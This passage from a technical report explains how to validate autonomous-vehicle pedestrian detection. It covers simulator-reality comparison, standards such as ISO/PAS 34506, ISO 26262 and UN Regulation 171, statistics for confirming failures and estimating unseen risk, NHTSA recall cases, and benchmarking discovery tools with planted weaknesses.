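The sensitivity maps are also uncertain, because a second way of computing them ranked the generators differently for steering and lane lines. None of the three models is a pedestrian detector. Safaei and colleagues offer their method as a diagnostic rather than a safety certificate. It would still be useful for the bicycle, by showing whether the detector relies on the same features in real and simulated images. If it relies on legs in real images but on the clean outline of the figure in simulated ones, covering the legs in the simulator will have no effect, and engineers will wrongly dismiss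 the danger.

#### Test whether failures recur

Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting how often simulation and reality disagree in each direction, but few researchers do. Of the 235 studies, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, but only eight reported pass/fail results or how often a person had to take over from the system.

Suppose that the manufacturer runs 60 matched crossings and records whether the car decides to brake in time:

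| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 6 |
| Passes in simulation | 3 | 39 |

The results agree in 51 crossings, or 85%, but even a useless simulator in which the car always passes would agree in 45, or 75%. The simulator's errors are more informative. It missed three of the 15 real failures (20%), and six of its 18 failures were false alarms (33%). With only 15 real failures, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. More simulated runs would not narrow this range, because its width depends on the number of real failures.

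Matched runs can, however, reduce the amount of real driving needed to estimate an average. *Sim2Val* (2025) used paired real drives and reconstructions to estimate how close a car came to other objects at intersections. The correlation between the real and simulated values was 0.995. Combining 138 real drives with simulated ones made the estimate as precise as 807 real drives alone would have. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the simulator is right about each drive. A simulator that always adds 2 m to the distance would correlate perfectly with reality but show some collisions as near misses.

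When a simulated result differs from the real drive, engineers have to find the part of the simulator responsible. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) narrows the search by replaying 50 recorded clips twice, once with perception results taken from the real drive and once with the detector working on simulated sensor data. Both replays used the same simulated traffic and vehicle movement, so any additional deviation in the second points to the simulated images or the detector's response to them.

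#### State the conditions

The result holds only for the conditions the matched scenes covered. A manufacturer might write that the simulator predicts late braking for one camera and one detector version, at dusk on dry asphalt, at 30 to 50 km/h, with an adult dummy 20 to 40 m away. Fog and children would be outside that validated range. A new detector version also needs a new comparison, because it may react differently to the same artificial details.

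The statement should name the parts of the simulator as well. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found one gap in perception and another in how the vehicle carries out commands. More realistic images don't reduce the second gap. The paper recommends testing first in software, then with a real vehicle in a virtual environment to test control, and finally with real and virtual elements mixed in the camera image. Its experiments used a small model vehicle on simple tracks, so the gap sizes it measured may not apply to cars.

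### ISO/PAS 34506 and UN Regulation No. 171

In October 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated driving. A virtual test environment comprises the simulator, the sensor models and the supporting software. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme works at three levels:

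- **Performance** of the environment. For the bicycle test, this would include how well its results match the track.
- **Process** by which the developers built it, such as how they control changes and test new versions.
- **Usage**, such as whether the people running it keep within the validated conditions.

The scheme covers replayed recordings, in which the car's actions don't affect what happens, as well as simulations that respond to the car. It does not cover validating individual models, such as a camera model, so a manufacturer can't rely on it alone to show that the detector responds to simulated reflective strips as it does to real ones. Highways News reports that the scheme can support the evidence for approval under UN Regulation No. 185 but does not replace that regulation's requirements.

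Annex 5 of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers the same problem for driver assistance that continuously supports steering and speed control while the driver stays responsible. (UNECE is the UN body that hosts the agreements on vehicle rules.) Emergency braking alone is not such a system, but the principles are general. The annex recommends assessing five properties:

| Property | Question for the assessor |
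|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulation do, and what risks come with it? |
| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce real data? |
| Correctness | Are the data and algorithms sound? |
| Usability | Do its users have the training and procedures they need? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this system within its stated limits? |

Annex 5 is more explicit about what a manufacturer should show than the published scope of the ISO document. It lists sensor models among the parts that a manufacturer can validate, separately or together with the rest. It suggests comparing detection rates, time to collision and the moment braking begins. The manufacturer should store every version that produced data for approval, find the inputs that affect the results most, and describe everything in a simulation handbook. The assessor may audit the handbook and run tests.

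The annex sets no numerical limit for the difference between simulation and reality. The manufacturer chooses a tolerance, justifies it and adds a safety margin for the remaining uncertainty. For instance, if the car must decide to brake at least 16.7 m before the pedestrian, and the simulator's estimate of that distance can be wrong by 1.5 m, the car should have to decide at least 18.2 m before the pedestrian in simulation. This flexibility is reasonable because different tests need different accuracy, but it makes the assessor's judgement of the tolerance very important.

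### Do these rules fit a learned simulator?

Some of the rules apply to world models without much change. A manufacturer can store each version of a model, train its users and compare its output with recorded drives. Under Annex 5, engineers should also be able to repeat a run exactly, even if the simulation involves chance. They can usually do this by saving the random numbers along with the inputs.

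Other rules assume that people designed the simulator part by part. Engineers who write a fog formula can list what it leaves out, but a world model's assumptions are spread over numbers learned from video. Checking the program code won't reveal that the model draws bicycles badly at dusk. The annex also requires records of the data and an explanation of how the manufacturer gained confidence in outside products. Both are difficult to provide when another company trained the model on a vast video collection. The hardest requirement is to choose validation scenes that give confidence in the scenes not chosen, because the range of scenes that a written instruction can produce has no clear boundary.

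Engineers can check a fully generative world model against reality by starting it from a recorded scene, giving it the recorded steering and braking, and comparing what follows with the recording. This is harder than with a game engine, because other drivers might reasonably have reacted differently, so a mismatch need not be an error. Oefinger and colleagues call the gap between such a model and reality immeasurable, because no recording exists of the futures it generates. That is too strong for scenes that start from a recording, but it holds for an invented scene, such as the elephant, where there is nothing to compare.

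They propose that a world model should pass five levels in order:

0. Its video looks plausible.
1. The scene responds to the car's actions.
2. The developer states the conditions and the length of time for which the responses are valid, and the program refuses anything else.
3. Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure.
4. Results in simulation predict results in reality within the stated conditions.

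Vista and Epona passed levels 0 and 1. For level 2, the researchers measured only how long the models followed commands, and they say general methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs don't yet exist. Level 2 is especially important for emergency braking because world models learn mostly from ordinary driving, in which drivers rarely brake as hard as they can.

The proposal appeared in July 2026, before ISO/PAS 34506. Much of it could fit within the ISO scheme's performance and usage levels. But Daniel Quirke of Wayve, an automated-driving developer that contributed to the scheme, told Highways News that he hoped the scheme would develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

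Until a world model reaches level 4, a car's failures in its simulated tests are more useful than its passes. If the car hits a person pushing a bicycle in generated fog, engineers can recreate the crossing with a dummy and find out whether the danger is real. If the car stops, it may have done so only because the generated bicycle was easier to see than a real one.

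## Confirming findings and estimating what the search missed

By now the manufacturer has a list of suspected weaknesses in its pedestrian detector, drawn from test images, edited pictures and simulated crossings. Some are flukes, and others are real but hardly matter. The list also omits any weaknesses the searches missed. Engineers have to remove the flukes before they decide what to repair, and they have to estimate the danger that remains.

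### Findings that are only bad luck

The detector missed 5 of the 40 people pushing bicycles at dusk. Suppose its true miss rate for them is 4%, the same as for everyone else. The probability of exactly *k* misses is then

C(40, *k*) × 0.04ᵏ × 0.96⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 40. The probabilities for zero to four misses add up to 0.979, so the chance of five or more is about 0.021.

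For a single group chosen in advance, that would be fairly good evidence of a weakness. But a program that searches 1,000 groups of 40 will find about 21 that look at least this bad, even if the true miss rate is 4% in every group. An engineer who saw only those 21 groups would wrongly conclude that the detector had 21 weaknesses.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of groups. To keep the chance of even one false finding below 5%, each group would need a probability below 0.00005, which means at least nine misses among 40 people. Many real weaknesses would fail that test. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false findings among those accepted. Suppose the search of 1,000 groups gives these results:

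| Misses among 40 people | Groups expected by chance | Groups found | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 21 | 60 | 35% |
| 6 or more | 4.9 | 42 | 12% |
| 7 or more | 1.0 | 30 | 3% |

If the engineer tolerates a false share of 10%, only the 30 groups with seven or more misses pass. For groups of different sizes, the program sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at rank *k*, that is no larger than *k* × *q* / *m*, where *q* is the tolerated false share and *m* is the number of groups. It accepts every group up to and including that rank. *m* must count every group the program examined, because a tool that reports 50 groups may have examined 50,000.

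Groups such as "dusk", "bicycle" and "bicycle at dusk" also share many of the same people, so a few unlucky misses can make dozens of groups look bad together. To measure this effect, a program assigns the 800 misses to pedestrians at random, repeats the whole search and counts the groups that look as bad as the real ones. After a hundred of these shuffles, the engineer knows roughly how many findings luck alone produces with this tool and data set. Pictures of the same person have to stay together in each shuffle because the detector tends to miss the same person repeatedly.

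The bicycle group fails the 10% limit, but this doesn't rule out a hazard, because a true miss rate of 12.5% would also typically produce five misses in 40. If the hazard analysis had named people pushing bicycles before the search, as it should have after the Tempe crash, the engineer could test that group by itself, without correcting for the other 999. Engineers have to write such predictions down beforehand, since almost any group seems like an obvious hazard once its misses are known.

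For a first screening, it may be acceptable for even a third of the flagged groups to be false alarms, because discarding a real weakness could lead to a death, while checking 60 groups takes some filming and labelling.

### Checking with fresh data

To confirm the finding, the engineer fixes the description, detector version and sample size before collecting new pictures. Suppose the detector misses 36 of 200 people pushing bicycles at dusk in the new pictures. The miss rate is 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 24%. If the true rate were 4%, the chance of 36 or more misses would be less than one in a trillion, so the result would still be statistically significant after correcting for tests of 1,000 groups.

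The first sample was too small to rule this out, since its interval runs from about 5% to 26%. More often, the rate is lower in the second sample, because the search picked the group for its high miss rate in the first, and any part of that rate due to chance does not carry over. The manufacturer should therefore report the rate from the second sample alone rather than pool the two.

Fresh data means new people, places and evenings. If the 200 pictures showed 20 people ten times each, the effective sample size would be

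*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of pictures per person and ρ measures how alike the results for one person are, from 0 (no more than for two strangers) to 1 (always the same). With ρ at 0.3, the 200 pictures are worth about 54 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 10% and 30%.

A failed replication needs the same care. If the detector missed 8 of 200 people, the interval for the miss rate would be about 2% to 8%, and the engineer could reasonably move the group down the list. Two misses among 20 people would be too little evidence to confirm or reject the finding.

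The confirmed rate still applies only to single pictures, so the engineer has to test whole crossings as well.

### Which findings to repair first

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes estimating risk by multiplying a scenario's exposure, its crash probability and the severity of the crash, and then adding the results for all scenarios. The same product can rank confirmed findings. The figures here are invented:

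| Finding | Encounters per billion km | Share that end in a crash | Chance of severe injury in a crash | Severe injuries per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road worker in reflective clothing at night | 5 | 40% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Person pushing a bicycle at dusk | 20 | 10% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Braking for a road sign on a motorway | 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2 |

Exposure, meaning how often a situation occurs, is usually the hardest number to obtain. Manufacturers can estimate it from data that vehicles upload in normal driving, but they can't just multiply the frequencies of separate conditions. If 1% of people crossing the road push a bicycle and 5% cross at dusk, multiplying gives 0.05% for people who do both. The real share could be three times as high if many people wheel their bicycles home after work in winter. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to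 account for dependence between conditions.

When an exposure figure is mostly a guess, it is safer to rank the finding by the upper end of the plausible range. A low rank postpones a repair, but the finding stays on the list and its risk still counts towards the total.

### Retesting after a repair

Suppose the manufacturer trains the detector on more pictures of people with bicycles. The 200 confirmation pictures may have influenced that work, so the retest needs new ones. If the repaired detector misses 6 of another 200 people, its miss rate is 3%, with an interval of about 1% to 6%, which is clearly better than 18%. If the first repair had failed and the engineers had tested four more repairs on the same 200 pictures, the best result would again be partly due to luck, so they should reserve some pictures for testing the final version.

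The other groups also need retesting because a repair can worsen performance on them, as Chen and colleagues found. Comparing 1,000 groups before and after the repair will produce some apparent declines by chance, so the same correction applies.

### What a clean record proves

If each test fails with probability *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests in a row all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would give such a record only 5% of the time:

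(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 crossings without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. The same calculation gives the test distance in ISO 21448 and the 0.15% limit for the truck planner that completed 2,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash. A single failure in *n* trials raises the limit to about 4.7 / *n*.

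Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied the rule to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. At the time, the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, they would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

or about 443 million km, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths to be that precise.

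Fleets are much larger now. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), a recall in November covered 4,488 Waymo vehicles. On Kalra and Paddock's assumptions, that many cars could drive 275 million miles in just over three months. A fleet this large helps with monitoring after release but does little to inform the decision to release. The limit also applies only to the software that drove those miles, and a new version can bring a new failure.

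### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

A failure rate doesn't show whether the next failure will be a familiar one. Statisticians can estimate this from how often each kind has occurred so far. Suppose the manufacturer drives randomly chosen routes, records 200 independent detector failures and sorts them into 31 kinds:

| Times a kind occurred | Number of kinds | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 14 | 14 |
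| Twice | 6 | 12 |
| Three or more | 11 | 174 |

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is

*N*₁ / *N* = 14 / 200 = 7%

where *N*₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once and *N* the total number of failures. To see why, take one of the 200 failures at random and pretend that it is the next one to occur. It is new, compared with the other 199, only if its kind occurred once, and the chance of picking such a failure is 14 in 200.

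With so few failures, a standard approximation gives a range of about 2% to 12% for the true figure. If the detector fails once every 100,000 km, the central estimate implies a new kind of failure about every 1.4 million km.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the method to machine learning and extends it from conditions absent from the data to conditions with too few examples to rely on. In this example, the kinds seen once or not at all account for an estimated (14 + 2 × 6) / 200 = 13% of future failures. The paper also mentions Chao's lower bound, a related estimate of the number of unseen kinds, which here gives 14² / (2 × 6), or at least 16 more.

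All these numbers depend on how engineers define a kind, so they should settle the definitions before they count. In Ghazal and colleagues' simulations, 408 collisions counted as about 404 different kinds, so the Good-Turing estimate would be close to 100%. If the engineers sorted the same collisions into five broad causes, the estimate might be zero. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, and the unseen 7% could include the most dangerous failures.

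### What scenario coverage leaves out

Coverage usually means the share of a defined set of scenarios that the tests have reached. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, ISO 21448 requires scenarios that represent the whole ODD and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

Suppose the 20,000 pedestrians in the test set fill 1,500 of the 2,400 combinations in the search space, a coverage of 62.5%. If 300 combinations contain exactly one pedestrian, the Good-Turing estimate is 300 / 20,000 = 1.5%. Although the test set lacks 37.5% of the combinations, only about one in 67 pedestrians the cars meet would then fall into one of them, provided the test set is a random sample of those pedestrians.

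High coverage can be just as misleading, because it can make testing look more thorough than it was. A combination counts as covered after one detected pedestrian, but one detection reveals almost nothing about the miss rate. To show a miss rate of at most 4% in every combination, the manufacturer would need to test 75 pedestrians in each, or 180,000 in all, without a single miss. If the list of clothing omits reflective strips, the tests can reach 100% coverage without including them.

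How much repairs reduce the remaining risk depends on how that risk is spread across weaknesses. Suppose two cars each fail once in 10,000 km. The first has ten weaknesses, each causing a failure once in 100,000 km, so repairing five of them halves the risk. The second has 10,000 weaknesses, each causing a failure once in 100 million km, so repairing 100 of them lowers the risk by only 1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that when the risk has a "heavy tail" of many rare hazards like this, finding enough of the unknown ones may be unaffordable.

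### Why these estimates need a separate random sample

The 3/*n* rule and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that the cases are drawn independently from the traffic in which the car will drive. An adaptive search violates this assumption by design, because it uses earlier results to choose the next case.

Suppose a program simulates 3,000 foggy crossings without a collision. The rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate at three divided by 3,000, or 0.1%. That limit doesn't apply to traffic, or even to traffic in fog, because most of the runs may have been variations of one harmless crossing. A search that finds collisions overstates the rate, because it concentrates on the cases most likely to fail.

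The Good-Turing estimate can be even further off. In the lunar lander experiment, adaptive stress testing covered only 3% of the known failures. If each kind of failure in its output occurred many times, the estimated chance of finding a new kind would be zero. A program rewarded for novelty produces many kinds once each, which inflates the estimate of the unseen share. Engineers also can't conclude much when a search stops finding anything new, because it may have run out of failures or it may be stuck.

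Importance sampling can correct the failure rate if the engineers know how likely the search was to generate each run. A separate random sample is simpler. Before the search begins, the manufacturer randomly selects drives from roads, hours and weather that match the planned use, and withholds them from everyone who searches for or repairs weaknesses. Engineers run the final detector on these drives once.

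Both estimates are then valid for that detector, as long as the engineers count independent drives instead of neighbouring frames. The sample also shows how much of the problem the search has explained. If it contains 40 failures and 30 match weaknesses on the confirmed list, about a quarter of all failures are still unexplained, with an interval of 14% to 40%. (A tool's detection rate is a different measure, which engineers obtain from failures they already know about.)

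At one failure per 100,000 km, collecting 40 failures takes about 4 million km of random driving, and the sample may still contain none of the rare, lethal kind. The manufacturer needs the search to find rare dangers and the random sample to estimate the overall failure rate. Once engineers start repairing the ten unexplained failures, the sample becomes development data, and the next estimate requires a new sample.

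### What recalls and investigations show

Failures on public roads offer an outside comparison. In the US, a manufacturer that recalls vehicles has to file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which also runs its own investigations. These are six cases from 2025 and 2026:

| Case | Vehicles | Reported events | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, poor visibility (open investigation) | About 3.2 million | Nine crashes, one death | Perception and driver warning (alleged) |
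| Waymo, gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | Detection or the response to it |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | At least 13 entries | Recognition, wrong priorities or both |
| Waymo, school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Prediction and planning |
| Waymo, flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | One car drove into a flooded section | Planning |
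| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents, no collisions | Not established |

#### Perception failures and mixed cases

The Tesla inquiry, the clearest perception case, concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in glare and airborne obscurants such as dust, in which the software failed to recognise that its cameras were impaired or warned the driver only just before impact. Investigators found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla judged that an update to the software that recognises impaired cameras might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation,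 but it has not ruled the system defective.

The Waymo filings are less clear about causes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions with gates and chains to the way its software detected the object or responded to it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. An engineer outside the company can't tell how many of these events began with a perception error.

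Another open inquiry concerns a Waymo car that hit a child in January 2026, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA's opening summary doesn't establish whether the car detected the child late or approached too fast for a street with areas it couldn't see.

#### Planning failures

Two of the recalls would hardly count as failures in a test of perception. On the flooded road, the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, which narrows their operational design domain (ODD).

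NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing lights but then moved off too early. Waymo had designed the software not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had not caused the behaviour until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it began to classify the cars as being in the way. A clean record for the previous version would therefore not have shown that the new one was safe.

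#### Repairs that did not end the problem

Waymo finished installing a software fix for the school-bus problem in November 2025, after what it called successful validation. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the installation (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny blog, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

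At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A retest that recreated only the original prediction error would not have caught the assistant's mistake. Retests have to cover every way the hazardous behaviour, here passing a stopped school bus, could occur.

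All the affected cars had the construction-zone remedy by 29 June 2026, but Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The similar behaviour doesn't prove that the cause was the same.

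#### Would a search have found them?

We can't tell from the records, which contain few details of what the companies tested before release. Any sensible list of test conditions would include fog, glare and traffic cones, but a search might have used unrealistic glare, or put the cones where the software happened to handle them well. A search that tested only the detector would have missed the school-bus failure. Simulated drives comparing the old and new releases might have found it, if they included a school bus and the right timing.

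A hazard can persist after it is discovered. When NHTSA began its inquiry in May 2024, Waymo had already identified gates and chains as an area for improvement and was working on updates. The weakness was already in area 2 of ISO 21448 (known hazardous scenarios), but the cars kept hitting such barriers until that December.

Engineers cannot treat recalls as a random sample of failures, because an error that nobody films or reports may never reach the regulator. Media reports prompted the school-bus inquiry, for example (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven, so NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode in *Information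 Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which poor-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise.

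## Showing that the discovery tool can be trusted

If a tool reports that the detector misses people pushing bicycles at dusk, engineers can check this with pictures of new people, so they do not have to trust the tool. An empty report gives them nothing to check, and it could mean either that the detector has no weaknesses or that the tool failed to find them. Evidence that the tool works therefore matters most when a manufacturer wants to rely on an empty report.

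### Tool confidence levels in ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262 contains rules for the software that engineers use to build or test a product. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* explains the two ratings used in these rules. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce an error into the product nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if engineers have high confidence that they would prevent or notice the malfunction, TD2 if they have medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise.

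The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL). Tools rated TI1 or TD1 are TCL1 and need no qualification. A TI2 tool is TCL2 if its error detection is TD2 and TCL3 if it is TD3, and both levels require qualification. Siemens, which sells design tools, warns against advertisements for tools that have "achieved" TCL2, because the level describes how a project uses a tool and not how good the tool is. The same discovery tool can therefore fall into any of the three levels:

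| Use of the discovery tool | What an error in the tool could do | Plausible rating |
|---|---|---|
| It suggests extra conditions, and all planned tests go ahead | Nothing that the planned tests would have prevented | TI1, so TCL1 |
| It reports failures that engineers reproduce with new data | Waste time until the reproduction fails | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 |
| It filters test images, and people review a sample of the rejects | Discard a real failure that the sample happens to omit | TI2 and TD2, so TCL2 |
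| It chooses which conditions engineers test on the track | Leave a dangerous condition untested | TI2 with TD2 or TD3, so TCL2 or TCL3 |
| Its empty report replaces other tests | Let a hazard reach the road | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 |

An assessor could dispute some of these ratings. The first, for example, no longer holds if engineers shorten their own list of conditions because they expect the tool to complete it. According to *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019), several machine-learning tools are likely to end up at TCL2 or TCL3 because other checks rarely reveal their errors, and their complexity could make them difficult to qualify.

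A manufacturer can lower the level by adding an independent check. The random sample of drives from the previous section would probably reveal common failures that the tool missed, but not rare, lethal ones, so the tool would still be at TCL3 for those.

The standard offers four qualification methods. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, lists these recommendations for TCL3 from the 2011 edition:

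| Method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence from earlier use | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development to a safety standard | Recommended | Highly recommended |

For a discovery tool, validation is the best choice at every level. Earlier use is reasonable evidence for a compiler, because programmers sooner or later notice if it corrupts their programs. But a discovery tool could overlook a hazard in 20 projects without anyone noticing, unless someone traced an accident back to the search. A well-run development process doesn't show how many hazards the tool finds either.

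ISO 26262's recommendations for qualifying tools cover only ASIL A to D. A manufacturer that has rated its perception software QM therefore has little reason under the standard to qualify the discovery tool, but an assessor may still doubt a report that lists no hazards.

### The gap in ISO/PAS 8800

The newer specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), leaves this problem open. Its scope excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. According to ISO's contents list, clause 15 does cover confidence in the frameworks and software that developers use to build AI models. A program that sorts a table of errors by weather and clothing could fall under that clause, but if a language model writes the tags in the table, the manufacturer gets no specific guidance for that part.

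ISO marks the specification as due for revision. A proposed second part was abandoned on 16 March 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute. For now, a manufacturer has to make its own argument, centered on a measurement of how often the tool finds failures that exist.

### Measuring a detection rate with planted failures

Nobody knows all the weaknesses of a real detector, so nobody can count the ones a discovery tool misses. Stanford AI Lab gives this as the reason for building models with known weaknesses. In *Domino* (2022), each test consists of a labelled data set, a model trained on it, and a record of which images belong to the weak group. The testers give the tool the data and the model but withhold the record.

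The public collection that grew out of this work, dcbench, has 886 such tests. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) lists three kinds of planted weakness in it, and engineers could plant each kind in a copy of the pedestrian detector:

| Kind | How to plant it in the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Remove most people away from crosswalks from the training images |
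| Rare group | Remove most people pushing bicycles |
| Wrong labels | Delete the boxes around half of the road workers |

A test of the tool could then run as follows:

1. Engineers choose weaknesses from the hazard analysis, train a modified copy of the detector for each, and check that the copy really misses the intended group more often.
2. A second team, which doesn't know what the first team planted, runs the tool with the data, settings and time limit of the real search.
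3. A third person compares the results with the record, using a matching rule that everyone agreed on beforehand.

The rule for matching a reported group to a planted one can change the result considerably. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb et al., 2022) uses precision, the share of the reported group that belongs to the planted group, and recall, the share of the planted group that the tool has recovered. If the planted weakness affects 120 people and the tool returns a group of 50 that includes 45 of them, precision is 90% and recall is 37.5%. A rule that requires 80% precision and 50% recall would count this as a miss.

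That rule is too strict if engineers only want a lead, since 45 pictures of people with bicycles would probably give them the right idea. But it is reasonable if they plan to estimate how many people are at risk from the reported group. The discovery rate, called the detection rate here, is the share of planted weaknesses that meet the rule. The false discovery rate covers reported groups that match no planted weakness, though some of those may be real weaknesses the detector already had.

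A looser measure can favour a tool that reports many groups. To calculate precision at 10, Konforti and colleagues match each known slice with the most similar group in the tool's output, so a tool that returns thousands of groups has thousands of chances to match each slice.

The strength of the planted weakness also matters. Suppose that the tool follows the rule from the previous section and accepts a group of 40 people only if the detector missed at least seven. The chance that a weak group reaches seven misses is

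| True miss rate of the group | Chance of at least seven misses among 40 |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |

Even a perfect search would overlook the weakest group in about three out of four test sets because the data set is too small. A manufacturer that plants only weaknesses with a 50% miss rate will measure a high detection rate that doesn't apply to milder weaknesses. It should report this rate together with the strength of the planted weaknesses and the number of pictures per group.

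### What an empty report is worth

Suppose the manufacturer estimates from earlier projects that a new detector has a 30% chance of containing a hazard of a given kind, such as missing people in unusual clothing. Assume that there are no false alarms, because engineers confirm every finding. If *d* is the tool's detection rate, the chance that the hazard exists despite an empty report is

0.3 × (1 − *d*) / (0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7)

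It may be easier to picture 1,000 new detectors, 300 of which have the hazard:

| Detection rate | Hazards found | Hazards missed | Empty reports | Share of empty reports that hide a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 270 | 30 | 730 | 4% |
| 36% | 108 | 192 | 892 | 22% |

The lower rate is the share of planted slices that Domino found on its 2022 benchmark. An empty report from a tool with that rate would lower the estimated chance of a hazard only from 30% to 22%, which hardly justifies cancelling a track test. The result also depends on the starting figure. If that were 60%, an empty report from the better tool would leave a 13% chance. The manufacturer should therefore state the detection rate separately, so that an assessor who disagrees with the 30% can redo the calculation.

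The detection rate is an estimate. A tool that finds 18 of 20 planted weaknesses has a measured rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the tool reports no hazards, the chance that one exists is 12% at the low end of that interval and 0.5% at the high end. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%, the tool would have to find 29 of 29 planted weaknesses, or 59 of 61.

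The rate can also hide a weak spot, as a detector's average miss rate can. For example, the tool might find all 14 planted weaknesses that involve weather or clothing, but only four of the six that involve one object in front of another. The relevant result for a bicycle that covers someone's legs is then four out of six, with an interval from 22% to 96%.

#### Do planted failures resemble real ones?

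Planted failures are usually cleaner than real ones. SpotCheck, a benchmark by Plumb and colleagues, uses artificial pictures in which a model has to say whether a square is present. Testers make the model fail by varying features such as the background and the object's colour. According to *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), Plumb and colleagues found that existing tools struggled when a model had several blind spots at once. A real pedestrian detector almost certainly has several, so engineers should plant more than one in the same copy of the detector.

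A harder problem is that people can plant only weaknesses they can think of, while manufacturers want the tool partly to find conditions that nobody has thought of. Before Kidd and Spivey's tests, few engineers would have thought to plant a weakness to reflective strips.

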